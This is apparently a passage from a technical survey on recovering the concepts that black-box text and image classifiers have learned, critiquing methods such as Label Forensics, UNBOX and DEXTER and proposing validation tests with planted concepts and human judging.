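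On 30 ImageNet classes, Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar the resulting words were to the true class names. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the average similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.77 for the best method with full access to the classifier and to images. For ViT, a newer type, it was 0.49, higher than for any other method they tested. Random words scored 0.03. On a different test, which matched the words with real photographs, a method with full access did better on both classifiers.

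The words also pointed to features that the classifiers may use as shortcuts. Water, waves and sea animals often triggered the "snorkel" class, and general scenes of typing triggered "space bar". Carnemolla and colleagues argue that a low similarity to the class name can therefore reflect the classifier's bias rather than a fault in the method. That is possible, but any wrong answer could be excused this way, so each such case needs its own test, like the one with the ties. The method did fail in one case, where it couldn't settle on a description for "howler monkey", whose photographs often have dense foliage in patterns that are hard to describe.

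In its current form, the method would not work with hard labels. It treats a change in probability of more than 0.0001 as progress, so it can improve a description long before the class becomes the classifier's top choice. With hard labels, there would be no measurable progress until a picture got the label. An investigator could generate many pictures per description and use the share that get the label, as Zhang and colleagues do, but would need 10,000 pictures to measure that share in steps of 0.0001. Even with probabilities, the search is slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, and each class takes up to 1,000 steps, or roughly four hours.

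*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from an overlapping group, needs still more access. It uses the classifier's parameters to calculate *gradients*, which show how a small change in the prompt would change the classifier's output. BERT fills in the missing words of a prompt, an image generator draws the completed prompt, and DEXTER uses the gradients to adjust the choice of words. Like the later method, it finds these words without training images. A language model then reads captions of 50 of the generated images and writes a report on the classifier's likely biases.

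Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 30 ImageNet classes, first from prompts that contained only the class name and then from prompts that *DEXTER* had found, and counted how many the classifier put in the intended class. For the 15 classes where the classifier relies on incidental features, it put an average of 43 pictures in the intended class with the class name and 63 with *DEXTER*'s prompts. For the other 15 classes, the averages were 86 and 88. So when a classifier has learned something other than its declared concept, the class name can be a poor description of what it recognises.

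They also checked whether the written reports contained invented claims. They added the most prominent feature from each report to the image prompt and found that the classifier's output for the class rose. This test works like submitting new texts written from a name. It is better evidence than the average rating of 4.0 out of 5 that human readers gave the reports, because those readers knew about the biases in the training data but could not see what the classifier had learned.

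### Starting with seeds or with descriptions

The five methods differ in what they need from the classifier and in where they begin.

| Method | Input | Needed from the classifier | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label Forensics | Text | Hard labels | Seeds |
| SASC | Text | A number for each text | Short word sequences |
| Domain Bridge | Images | Hard labels | A description |
| UNBOX | Images | Class probabilities | A description |
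| DEXTER | Images | Gradients | A prompt with missing words |

Starting with seeds lets the investigator look at texts with a known label before anyone proposes a name. The seeds may contain something no one would have thought to try, such as order numbers. But the pool limits how good the names can be, and a language model given twenty messages about late parcels won't suggest refunds.

A search that starts with descriptions tests each one on the classifier as it goes and gives its answer in words. It can also use texts outside the original pool. But it can find only concepts that a person could describe and a generator could produce, and it tends to settle on the first description that works. Zhang and colleagues consider this a strength, because one successful description quickly leads to many similar ones, but they warn that the search can get stuck on a merely adequate answer. In the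 shop example, the search could miss refund requests for this reason too.

For an undocumented text classifier, it is probably better to start with seeds and then search from the names. The investigator proposes names from both labels' seeds, ranks them by the difference on unseen texts, and submits new texts written from the best few. If "late delivery" comes out best, the investigator sets aside the twelve label 1 seeds that fit it and asks a language model to name the remaining eight. All eight are refund requests, so even a mediocre model should name them correctly.

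## Comparing the recovered concept with the true one

An investigator can compare a recovered name with the declared concept, the learned concept or the *training annotations*, which are the labels on M's training texts. If the shop's developer called label 1 "urgent" but the staff who labeled the training messages mostly gave label 1 to messages about late parcels and refund requests, the annotations already differ from the declared concept.

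The three can differ even for a documented classifier. The model page for NLP Town's *bert-base-multilingual-uncased-sentiment* describes a classifier that predicts the sentiment of product reviews in six languages, from one to five stars. The annotations are presumably the stars that customers gave. But a customer who loves a kettle may give it one star because the courier was late, so the stars don't always measure what the customer thinks of the product. Neither the page nor the stars determine what the classifier does with a news report. Du and colleagues don't name the sentiment classifier they tested, but their description fits this model.

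The concept the classifier learned is the fair standard for a method that uses only label queries. Du and colleagues instead compare the names they recover with the declared names, which they call ground truth. Declared names are easy to obtain, but a recovered name that differs from the declared one isn't necessarily wrong.

### When the recovered and declared names differ

A mismatch can mean that the recovery failed, or that it worked and M learned something other than its declared concept, as may have happened with the "no beard" label that seemed to depend on clothing. The investigator can test which explanation is right by writing new texts that fit one name but not the other and querying M for their labels.

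For the shop, "I must change my delivery address in the next ten minutes" is urgent but has nothing to do with lateness or refunds. "No hurry, but I'd like my money back for the lamp" is the reverse. The investigator writes 50 messages of each kind and looks at which label M usually returns:

| Urgent, other subject | Refund or late parcel, not urgent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The recovered name is right about M and the declared one is wrong |
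| 1 | 0 | The recovery failed |
| 1 | 1 | Each name covers part of the label |
| 0 | 0 | M needs both features or uses something else |

If M returned 1 for 4 of the first 50 messages and 44 of the second 50, there would be little doubt about which name fits better. If it returned 1 for 25 and 30, neither name would describe M well. It helps if the person writing the messages doesn't know which name is which, since they might otherwise make the refund requests sound angrier than necessary.

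To find out why the declared name is wrong, the investigator needs the training annotations in addition to this test. If the staff marked unhurried refund requests as urgent, M learned the annotations correctly and the mistake was the staff's. If they didn't, M probably learned a shortcut.

### The names for five known classifiers

Du and colleagues print one recovered name for each of their 18 labels:

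| Classifier | Declared name | Recovered name |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Anger | anger, hatred |
| | Disgust | disgust, discomfort |
| | Fear | fear, danger |
| | Joy | joy, cheerfulness |
| | Neutral | standards, balance |
| | Sadness | sadness, heartache |
| | Surprise | astonishment, surprise |
| Sentiment | Very negative | theft, fraud |
| | Negative | fatigue, weakened |
| | Neutral | conventional, tradition |
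| | Positive | effectiveness, effort |
| | Very positive | successful, happiness |
| Spam | Ham (legitimate) | brightness, cleanliness |
| | Spam | irrationality, trustlessness |
| Jailbreak | Clean prompt | brightness, relaxation |
| | Jailbreak | fulfillment, prerequisites |
| Toxicity | Non-toxic | responsibility, health |
| | Toxic | irrationality, harm |

Six of the seven emotion names contain the declared word itself. None of the other eleven names does.

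Du and colleagues judge these results more favourably. They consider the emotion names an almost one-to-one match and find that the sentiment names closely follow the scale from negative to positive. For the other three classifiers, they argue that the labels are less well defined or more subjective, but that the names still show coherent patterns. They find "fulfillment, prerequisites" less precise but still informative about the general intent of jailbreak prompts.

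The reading is fair about direction, since anyone who knows that a classifier filters spam would assign "irrationality, trustlessness" to spam and "brightness, cleanliness" to legitimate mail. But an investigator with an undocumented classifier doesn't know that it filters spam, and neither name suggests e-mail. The names also don't distinguish the classifiers from one another, because "brightness" appears for both legitimate mail and clean prompts, and "irrationality" for both spam and toxic text.

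The claim that jailbreak is poorly defined is also doubtful, since jailbreak prompts have a fairly specific purpose. The name "Fulfillment, prerequisites" might reflect prompts that set conditions for the chatbot's answer, but it could equally describe a university course catalogue. The jailbreak classifier's label consistency averaged 92%, so a region can keep its label reliably and still get a name that doesn't identify the task.

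The preprint calls the printed names "representative" but doesn't explain how they were chosen from the candidates or give their hit rates. If the person who chose them knew the declared names, the printed names are probably closer to the declared ones than an investigator's would be.

### Names that may come from the dictionary

The less successful names are similar in style. Most of the 36 words in the table are abstract nouns, and none refers to a kind of text, such as a message, prompt or review. This could be because the walk through WordNet starts with abstract words. A sentence for "cleanliness" would probably be about hygiene, and a spam filter would label it as legitimate. If several such sentences become seeds, a language model asked to name them may return the words they came from.

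The same explanation covers the successes. "Anger", "fear" and "joy" are dictionary words that name the emotions the classifier separates, and a sentence that illustrates "anger" is probably about someone angry. No dictionary word leads to jailbreak prompts in the same way, since even "jailbreak" would probably produce a sentence about escaping prisoners. The emotion classifier may therefore have been an unusually easy case.

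The harmful sentences that Du and colleagues added to the jailbreak pool don't seem to explain the name "fulfillment, prerequisites", which is an odd summary of harmful text. Perhaps few of those sentences became seeds.

None of this proves that WordNet is responsible. Du and colleagues aim for abstract words or phrases that generalise across the seeds, so the request to the language model could account for the style. Default labels, with seeds that share no subject, could account for names like "brightness, relaxation". Two checks would help to decide between these explanations:

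- **Random sentences.** Draw 20 sentences from the walk without regard to their labels, ask the same language model for a name, and repeat this many times. If names like "brightness, cleanliness" are common, they describe the walk and not legitimate mail. This takes no label queries.
- **Another source.** Rebuild the two spam pools from real messages and leave everything else unchanged. If the name for spam becomes something like "advertising", the WordNet sentences were the problem.

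The name "theft, fraud" could be partly correct about the concept the classifier learned. If the sentiment classifier learned from product reviews, as NLP Town's did, it may have seen many one-star reviews that accuse a seller of fraud. To test this, the investigator can submit very negative reviews that don't mention crime, such as "The kettle leaked all over my kitchen. Awful.", and very positive ones that do, such as "This lock keeps thieves out and works perfectly." If the kettle reviews get one star and the lock reviews get five, "theft, fraud" describes the seeds but not the label. If the lock reviews get one or two stars, the classifier responds to the subject of theft.

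### The undocumented classifier from Hugging Face

Du and colleagues also tried their method on a recently uploaded classifier with two labels, listed as sanderhs1/trained-mydata. It had no documentation, description of its training data or explanation of its labels. Its name gives no hint either, whereas the leaf classifier's name includes "beans", so this was a more realistic test.

The printed sentences for label 0 describe a company policy that is "quite nasty to employees", a poet whose language is hard to interpret, and a politician whose flattering remarks drew criticism. Those for label 1 describe a product launch that will satisfy customers, a man whose optimism makes him a joy to be around, and a surprisingly delicious meal. Du and colleagues infer that label 0 is negative and label 1 positive. They report that the contrast held across several paraphrases and when they made the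 sentences more varied.

To verify this, they compared the embeddings of each label's sentences with those of every label of the five known classifiers. For each known classifier, the table gives the most similar label and its cosine:

| Known classifier | Closest to label 0 | Cosine | Closest to label 1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Very negative | 0.3585 | Very positive | 0.3158 |
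| Spam | Ham | 0.3118 | Ham | 0.2357 |
| Toxicity | Non-toxic | 0.2760 | Non-toxic | 0.2332 |
| Jailbreak | Clean prompt | 0.1559 | Jailbreak | 0.2513 |
| Emotion | Sadness | 0.1472 | Anger | 0.2779 |

The best evidence in the table is that both labels are most similar to the sentiment classifier, at opposite ends of its scale and in the expected direction. If each label were equally likely to match any of the 18 known labels, this exact pair would come up by chance once in 324 times.

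The margins are small, though. For label 0, "very negative" leads legitimate mail by 0.047, and for label 1, "very positive" leads "anger" by 0.038. Du and colleagues don't report the number of sentences or how much the cosines vary between samples, so another sample might have changed the order.

The emotion row is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. "Sadness" is the emotion most similar to label 0, the supposedly negative label, with a cosine of 0.1472, so label 0's cosine with "anger" can't be higher than that. The supposedly positive label's cosine with "anger" is at least 0.13 higher than label 0's, and at least as high as its own cosine with "joy". The cosines evidently depend on things other than sentiment, perhaps the subjects of the sentences or their grammar.

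The comparison isn't an independent check, because the embeddings represent the same kind of sentences that a reader has already judged negative or positive. The cosines mostly repeat that judgement. The method also always returns a closest label, even if none of the five known classifiers does a similar task.

New label queries would be a better check. The three sentences below separate three descriptions that could all fit label 0, and the table shows the label that each description predicts:

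| Sentence | Anything negative | Unfavourable opinions | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The flood destroyed forty homes." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "I didn't enjoy the film." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "We won, you lucky idiots!" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Testing twenty variants of each of the three sentences would take 60 label queries. The classifier's developer hasn't confirmed the preprint's answer, so it remains an inference, though probably a correct one. The developer could settle which concept the labels were meant to represent by stating it on the model page, but these queries would still be needed as evidence of the concept the classifier learned.

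### Matching classifiers by their labels

A more direct way to match an unknown classifier to known ones is to send them all the same inputs and compare the labels. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) did this for image classifiers in *FBI*, to identify the known model, or modified version of one, behind a remote service. They used ordinary photographs and 1,081 classifiers, which they made by modifying 35 public models in ten ways.

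If the hidden classifier is one of a known set of candidates, the investigator can eliminate every candidate that gives a different answer. Maho and colleagues chose each photograph to leave as few candidates as possible, and they needed at most five photographs to identify the original model or its version. With two-label text classifiers, telling 1,081 candidates apart would take at least 11 queries, because each answer gives at most one bit of information.

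An undocumented text classifier is unlikely to be identical to a known one. For hidden classifiers outside their collection, Maho and colleagues measured how strongly two classifiers' answers depend on each other. With Z and Y for the two classifiers' labels on the same random input, the distance is

$$D=1-\frac{I(Z;Y)}{\min\big(H(Z),H(Y)\big)}$$

H is the *entropy*, the average number of bits in one classifier's label. I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one classifier's label reveals about the other's. D is 0 when the classifiers always agree and 1 when their labels are independent. Maho and colleagues had 1,000 classes, which would produce too many combinations to count, so they first replaced each answer with the position of the correct class in the classifier's list of top classes. With two or five labels, the investigator can use them directly.

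For two classifiers that each return both labels equally often, D is 0.29 if they agree on 95% of sentences, 0.72 if they agree on 80% and 1 if they agree on 50%. If they agree on only 5%, D is again 0.29, because swapping one classifier's label numbers would make them agree on 95%. Ignoring the numbering in this way suits an undocumented classifier, whose label numbers have no known order.

The investigator can also use the distance to conclude that none of the known models match. Maho and colleagues accept the closest known model only if D is below a threshold, chosen to keep false matches rare. For text, the investigator could measure the distances between known classifiers with unrelated tasks and set the threshold below nearly all of them.

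Every model gives the same answer to inputs that are too easy, and answers to inputs that are too hard are almost random. One of the selections that Maho and colleagues considered therefore keeps the inputs on which the known models disagree most. For the Hugging Face classifier, this would mean using sentences that each known classifier splits between its labels. A spam filter that labels every sentence as legitimate would provide no information, although legitimate mail came second for label 0 in the embedding comparison.

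A small distance doesn't prove that two classifiers have learned the same concept. Toxic comments are usually negative, so a toxicity detector and a sentiment classifier will often give related labels. The first sentences to read are those on which the unknown classifier and its closest match disagree.

### Training classifiers with planted concepts

A stronger test of label forensics needs classifiers whose learned concepts the experimenters know in advance. Singh and colleagues built such a test for functions that return a number. For hard labels, the experimenters could train whole classifiers on texts they had chosen:

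| Planted concept | Training texts with label 1 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Late deliveries | To see whether recovery works in an easy case |
| Joined | Late deliveries and refund requests | To see whether the name includes both parts |
| Misleading cue | Complaints, 95% of which have an order number | To see whether the name includes the cue |
| Form | Messages that end with an exclamation mark | To see whether a search by meaning finds a rule about punctuation |
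| None | Messages chosen at random | To see whether a name appears where none fits |

The test itself could go as follows:

1. One team trains the classifiers and numbers their labels at random.
2. The same team checks what each classifier has learned. For the misleading cue, it submits complaints without order numbers and other messages with them.
3. A second team gets access to the hard labels but not the names. It has a fixed number of label queries, and it may answer that a label has no short description.
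4. Judges who haven't seen the classifiers' training texts score the answers.

The check in step 2 is essential because training doesn't guarantee that M learns the intended concept. If M returns 1 for 8% of complaints without order numbers and 96% of non-complaints with order numbers, the correct answer is "contains an order number". A method that returned "complaints" would be wrong about M even though it matched the declared name.

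The judges could score the names in two ways. One is a matching test, in which a judge sees a recovered name and chooses the true concept from a list that includes similar concepts and "none of these". The list should mix labels from all the classifiers. Otherwise a judge could match "brightness, cleanliness" to legitimate mail just because the only alternative was spam.

In a prediction test, people read the recovered name and predict M's labels for new texts. This measures how useful the name is, but an incomplete name can still score well. If 60% of label 1 messages are about late deliveries and 40% are refund requests, someone who applies "late delivery" perfectly gets 60% of label 1 and all of label 0 right. With equal numbers of texts from each label, that person scores 80% while getting every refund request wrong. The experimenters should report accuracy separately for each part of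 a joined concept.

The prediction test also needs comparison groups. People without any name would get about 50% right, and people with the true description might get 95%, since nobody applies a description perfectly. "Late delivery" would then close at most two thirds of that gap. Another group could see only the seeds. If it did as well as the group with the names, putting the concept into words would not have improved predictions.

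The number of classifiers limits how precisely the test can estimate a method's success rate. If a method recovered 30 out of 40 planted concepts, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 60% to 86%. Sending more texts to each classifier wouldn't narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from how much concepts differ in difficulty. The five known classifiers that Du and colleagues used are too few for a useful estimate.

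### Asking people to judge names

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ran a study that could serve as a template for the human part of this comparison. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they were building a language model around a library of 33,732 concepts named by another language model. They wanted to check that the names described something a person would recognise and didn't just sound convincing.

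For each concept c in the study, they listed the words with the highest *lift*, which compares how common a word w is in the concept's texts with how common it is overall:

$$\text{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "parcel" makes up 2% of the words in the concept's texts and 0.4% of all words, its lift is 5. They left out very rare words because these can have a high lift by chance.

In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists, which covered 100 concepts from different fields. They wrote a name for each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognisable concept. Of the 303 responses, 55% gave a rating of 4 or 5, 27% gave a 3 and 17% gave a 1 or 2. Agreement between the raters was only moderate.

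In the second phase, eight people rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. Each list came with the language model's name, two names people had written in the first phase, and two names for similar concepts. In eight cases, a deliberately generic name replaced a missing human one. The order was random, the raters didn't know where a name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

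| Source of the name | Average rating | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| People | 3.50 | 402 |
| Concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 205 |
| Nearby concept in the library's classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

The language model's names got a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for human-written names. In direct comparisons, the language model's name had a 0.62 probability of scoring higher than a human one (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66). Its advantage was about half a point when the word list was moderately or very coherent, but only 0.22 points when it wasn't. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the names reflect real structure, since a model that invented plausible names should do about as well on incoherent lists as on coherent ones.

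The low ratings for similar concepts make the result more convincing, because they show that the raters didn't accept just any plausible phrase. But all eight people rated the same 20 concepts, which account for 160 of the 205 sets of ratings, so the averages depend heavily on those 20. The ratings also measure only how well a name fits a list of words, and a name that fits the words could still fail to predict how a classifier labels a new text.

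For label forensics, the raters should therefore see new texts along with the labels M gave them. For the spam label, they could compare "irrationality, trustlessness" with the declared name, with two names people wrote after reading the seeds, and with names recovered for other labels, such as the toxic label's "irrationality, harm". If the raters thought the toxic label's name fitted the spam just as well, the name recovered for spam would not be specific enough to identify the label.
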